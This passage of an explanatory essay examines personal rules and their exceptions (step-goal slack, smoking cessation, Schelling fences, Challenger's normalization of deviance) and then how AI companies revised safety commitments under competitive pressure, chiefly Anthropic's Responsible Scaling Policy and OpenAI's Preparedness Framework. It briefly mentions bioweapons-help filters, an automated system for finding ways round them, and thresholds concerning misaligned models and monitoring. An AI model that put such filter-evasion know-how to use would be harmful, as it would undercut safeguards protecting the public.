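There are reasons to be cautious about these results. A skip produced the same blue bar on a participant's progress chart as a successful day, so the chart itself may have encouraged people. Those who applied a skip recovered better the next day than those who missed the goal without applying one, but people who bother to press the button may already be more motivated. The group with weekly skips reported losing an average of 3.6 pounds, while the group with monthly skips reported losing only 0.4 pounds despite walking slightly more, so the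 weight result is hard to believe.

To deal with the problem of keener participants, Sharif and Shu controlled who failed in an online experiment in the persistence paper. They gave 1,206 people a series of five word puzzles and made the second either easy or impossible for most people to finish in time. Participants could then attempt up to three more. Those who needed all five points attempted 2.03 more puzzles on average after succeeding and 1.50 after failing. Failure made almost no difference to those who needed five points but had one emergency point, who attempted 2.04 after succeeding and 2.02 after failing.

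After one failure, people who needed five points could no longer reach the goal, so they had less reason to continue. People who needed only four points attempted an average of 1.79 puzzles after failing. The slack itself therefore accounts for a good part of the benefit, and calling it an emergency reserve adds a smaller and less certain benefit.

The field experiment is evidence against demanding perfection of yourself in everything. But it does not compare keeping a rule 100 percent of the time with keeping it 98 percent of the time. The people told to meet their goal every day met it on about 40 percent of days, and nobody had started with an unbroken record to protect.

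### Quitting smoking all at once

A smoking trial can look like evidence for strict rules. Lindson-Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Gradual Versus Abrupt Smoking Cessation*, randomly assigned 697 smokers in England either to quit abruptly on a set day or to cut down by three quarters over the two weeks before quitting. Both groups received counseling and nicotine replacement. Four weeks after the quit day, 49 percent of the abrupt group were still abstinent, compared with 39 percent of the gradual group. At six months, the figures were 22 and 15.5 percent.

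This is good evidence about how to stop, but from the quit day onward both groups had the same rule against smoking. Neither group was allowed an occasional cigarette, so the trial cannot show whether a strict rule works better than one with a reserve. The strict rule was also hard to keep, since more than three quarters of the abrupt group were smoking again within six months.

### Targets and prohibitions

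Walking 8,000 steps a day is a target, whereas not lying is a prohibition. Someone who walks too little on Tuesday can walk further on Wednesday and be about as fit by the weekend, but telling the truth twice on Wednesday does not undo Tuesday's lie. People can also miss a target for reasons unrelated to willpower, and participants in the step study blamed some of their misses on illness and work deadlines. A prohibition is usually possible to keep because it only requires a person not to do something. For example, Christensen could always stay off the court on a Sunday, even when that was hard.

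A target probably needs some slack, because even a committed person will sometimes miss it and has to carry on afterwards. With a prohibition, unavoidable failures are rarer, and an excuse is more likely to be invented. Targets and prohibitions aren't always distinct. A diet can set a calorie target and also ban doughnuts, and Polivy's dieters seem to have treated their daily limit as a ban they had already broken.

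A reserve set beforehand is also part of the rule. A person who promises to walk every day with two skips a week, and uses both, has kept the promise 100 percent of the time. A third skip would break it, and would be as easy to recognize as a first drink. Deciding on the day of the final to make an exception is different, because the rule did not already allow it. If Christensen had promised at sixteen never to play on a Sunday except in a championship final, playing in Bristol would not have broken his rule.

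A reserve may not suit every prohibition. The walkers tried to save their skips, but a smoker allowed two cigarettes a week might spend the week looking forward to them. None of these experiments gave people a fixed allowance of cigarettes or lies, so they don't show whether a reserve would help with the kind of rule Christensen cared about most.

### Fences and marginal thinking

*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a post on LessWrong, discusses when to follow the advice in Christensen's article. The author stops work when it is time to collect the children. On any given day someone else could collect them, and one more evening with the children adds little, so the marginal calculation favors staying at work. But it leaves out the habit of family dinners, which the author hopes will last until the children are teenagers.

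The post recommends Schelling fences for family life, moral rules and regular contact with people who share one's values, because the benefits are slow or hard to measure. It also recommends them where switching would set someone back, as when a pianist is tempted to take up the guitar, and where people have forgotten the reasons for an earlier decision. It favors marginal thinking when circumstances change quickly, when someone is making rules for other people or an organization, and when the rule concerns a measurable result that nobody fully controls. The step-count findings fit this last case fairly well. The advice about organizations assumes that a Schelling fence is a commitment to oneself, and that it becomes an ordinary formal rule once it applies to others.

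In the comments, one reader suggests that people should never break a rule, only replace it with a new one after checking that they would like the results. Another objects that a fence protects the behavior a person's current values recommend but may leave the values themselves free to change. The person could then suffer from keeping a rule they no longer believe in. The reply is that people acquire virtues through repeated action, so keeping to a fence strengthens the values behind it. The objector accepts that this happens but thinks the coercion is the larger effect, then makes an exception for cases where preventing a change of values matters much more than the discomfort.

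The dot experiments offer a little evidence on whether values change. After the third one, Reeck and Ariely asked participants to judge their own conduct. The continuous cheaters rated theirs as less ethical than other participants did, and they judged continuous cheating in general about as harshly as everyone else. But they expected to feel less ashamed of taking a ream of paper from work than the others did. A single round of cheating for pennies had apparently not changed their principles much. It may have made them care less about acting on those principles, or they may already have cared less before the experiment.

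## Do institutions keep safety commitments when competitors press them?

The person who makes a personal rule is the one who has to keep it, but the people who made an institution's promise may have left by the time it becomes hard to keep, as when Blockbuster retreated from online rental under a new chief executive. Outsiders may also have relied on the promise. An engineer might have taken a job because of a company's safety promise, or a legislator might have decided that a law could wait. Competitors can also make the promise harder to keep by not making one themselves, whereas Christensen's rule about Sundays was equally hard to keep whatever other people did with theirs.

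### Why dropping a safeguard can pay

Suppose firms A and B sell similar products, and each has to decide whether to keep a costly safeguard without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and each pair lists A's first.

| | B keeps it | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever institution B does, its competitor A does better by dropping the safeguard. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if B drops it. B is in the same position, so both drop it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Ainslie used the same prisoner's dilemma to describe one person on successive days, but that person's present and future selves share a future, which A and B do not.

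Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose each firm keeps the safeguard until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops it first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. If δ is the chance that each round is followed by another, keeping the safeguard yields an expected total of 3/(1 − δ), and dropping it yields 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is therefore better when δ is above one third.

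That assumes each firm notices at once what the other has done. If firms took four rounds to notice, δ would have to be above 76 percent. Firms that expect a race to end soon with one winner also have little to lose in later rounds. A legal penalty works even in a single round, because a fine of more than 1 for dropping the safeguard makes keeping it the better choice whatever the rival does.

If A commits unilaterally to keeping its safeguard, whatever B does, B can still get 4 by dropping its own. A could instead commit conditionally, promising to keep its safeguard only as long as B does. If B believes this and A can respond immediately, B gets 3 by keeping its safeguard and 1 by dropping it.

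These payoffs measure what the firms gain, not what happens to the public. They also leave out any influence one firm's example may have on others. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this influence is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies nearly always became more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that a leading company also draws its rivals into a faster race.

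### Challenger and the damaged O-rings

Exceptions can also accumulate without pressure from a competitor. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

Engineers had not designed the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters to withstand any erosion, yet they found some after the second flight in 1981. They tested how much damage a ring could take before it failed, and decided that the erosion was within a safe margin. As more flights came back with damaged rings, the earlier safe returns became part of the case for flying again. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers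 challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the shuttle launched at about 36°F.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal something it would once have treated as a warning. She found that NASA's managers had followed the procedures for reviewing risks and had not knowingly broken the rules. Each decision looked reasonable in light of the previous one. Managers had claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that any erosion showed the design wasn't working.

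NASA's acceptance of damage to the shuttle's joint is a clear case of the precedent effect, because people used each acceptance as evidence that the next was acceptable. But they believed they were learning how much damage the joint could tolerate, not making an exception "just this once", so a resolution never to make exceptions might not have stopped them. A bright-line rule would have helped only if someone had written before the first flight that any erosion would ground the shuttle.

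### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels at which a model could become dangerous and the safeguards each level would require. Under the policy, the company would pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. One set of safeguards, called ASL-3, includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security against theft of the model.

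Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, quote a 2023 footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the policy's second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to act.

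Anthropic replaced the promise on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better, and it must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only an industry recommendation.

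Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to go ahead would be greatest.

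Anthropic also allows for "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. Christensen wrote about the margin between one step and the next, and this margin is between one company and the rest, but the reasoning can mislead in a similar way. If five companies each add one unit of risk, each can call its own share small even though the total is five units. When this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

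### The reasons for the change and the objections

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. That could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

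Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

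Critics reply that a promise to hold back matters only when rivals are pressing ahead, and that if a company revises its promise under that pressure, outsiders have little reason to expect it to keep the next one. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic over the change, partly because the company had not corrected the impression that the pause was binding. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. Still, they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather it state its limits honestly than make a commitment it would not keep.

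People also disagree about what the original idea required. In comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post about the rewrite, one reader argues that it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as ending whenever other companies refused to do the same. Another points out that early descriptions of the idea discussed escape clauses and relied on such policies leading to government action.

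Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *responsible scaling policy v3*, led the rewrite and had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He says one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that for this it was enough that falling short would be embarrassing. There is some evidence that this worked, since Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. But embarrassment may motivate a company less once it has revised a promise and carried on much as before.

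### Since the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments don't cover. Some revisions strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Other revisions gave the company more discretion. For example, it now has to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

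According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, meeting one of its nonbinding goals almost three months early. That is encouraging, though the company chose the goal and judged the result itself.

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on expectations about future models and did not think its newest released model met the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the response to meeting the threshold includes more security research, monitoring and outside review, but no automatic pause.

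Anthropic then slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

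So Anthropic could still slow down after giving up its promise to pause. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it. A binding promise would have mattered most if a rival had pulled ahead and Anthropic had wanted to resume early.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

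In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

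| Policy | What the company promises | What competitors can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if required safeguards aren't ready | It may loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause if required safeguards aren't ready | It may lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have strong safeguards before releasing high-risk systems | It may adjust them after a rival's release, subject to the conditions above |
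| Anthropic, February 2026 | Maintain existing safeguards and work toward public goals | It promises to delay only if it clearly leads or all close rivals have strong safeguards |

OpenAI starts from a stronger requirement than Anthropic now does and sets conditions for weakening it, while Anthropic sets conditions for strengthening its own. OpenAI's conditions do restrain it, but its minimum falls with the standards of the least careful rival. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and would do so under competitive pressure.

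### Which cases fit Christensen's pattern?

Applying Christensen's argument to these cases is an inference, because the comparison does not appear in Vaughan's work, the companies' policies or the criticism cited here. Christensen was mainly warning about quiet exceptions, where people break a rule and tell themselves that it still stands. NASA's decisions are the closest match, although the managers did not think they were breaking a rule.

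Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page several small lapses that it found in a 2024 review, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A small breach followed by a looser rule looks like Christensen's pattern, though the company disclosed the lapses, and its explanation that the old schedule led to rushed testing is plausible.

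The 2026 rewrite changed the rule openly, so outsiders could adjust how much they trusted the company. But a company that can rewrite a rule whenever it becomes hard to keep is in much the same position as Alexander's Gandhi, who can always swear a new oath.

The timing adds to this worry. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating its research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the requirement to make that case. The company had been publishing risk reports on its newest models anyway, so it had not simply avoided the work.

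The exceptions in Anthropic's policy also grew wider between 2023 and 2026. The 2024 change may have set a precedent that made the next one easier. It is equally possible that competition intensified enough to cause the rewrite without any earlier change.

A conditional commitment allows the exception in advance. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards and meets all its conditions, it has kept its promise, just as a walker who uses a permitted skip has kept to the rule. But the conditions are harder to check than skips are to count, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditions apply.

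One flaw in Anthropic's original threshold was that people could not easily tell when the company had crossed it. The current threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is also hard to apply. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

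Anthropic may not have been able to build the required safeguards alone, but it could always have kept its promise by stopping training. It might then have lost its place among the leading companies. Unlike a Schelling fence, which is a commitment to oneself, an organization's promise needs someone outside management who can enforce it. Neither version of Anthropic's policy gave any outsider the power to impose a pause.

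### What the law enforces

Some laws now provide part of that enforcement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

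This makes a quiet exception riskier, because a company that ignores its own framework may have broken the law. But the company largely decides what goes into the framework, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A fine of $1 million is small compared with what a leading company might gain by releasing a model sooner. In the two-firm game, breaking the rule would carry a penalty of less than 1, and rewriting it would carry none.

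SB 53 also may not cover everything a company has promised. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, it would not automatically breach its legal duty to follow the framework, though misleading the public about the promise could still be unlawful.

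The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to proceed with a model only if they judge that it meets them. Signing is voluntary, and the companies write the criteria, but regulators can question their judgment.

None of these laws holds every competitor to the same specific level of safeguards. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defense of scaling policies, argued that they could reduce risk but not replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them and oversight would be inadequate. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic thinks the problem is collective action, it should campaign harder for stronger rules. In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation with mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies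 and limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, but Congress has not passed such a law.
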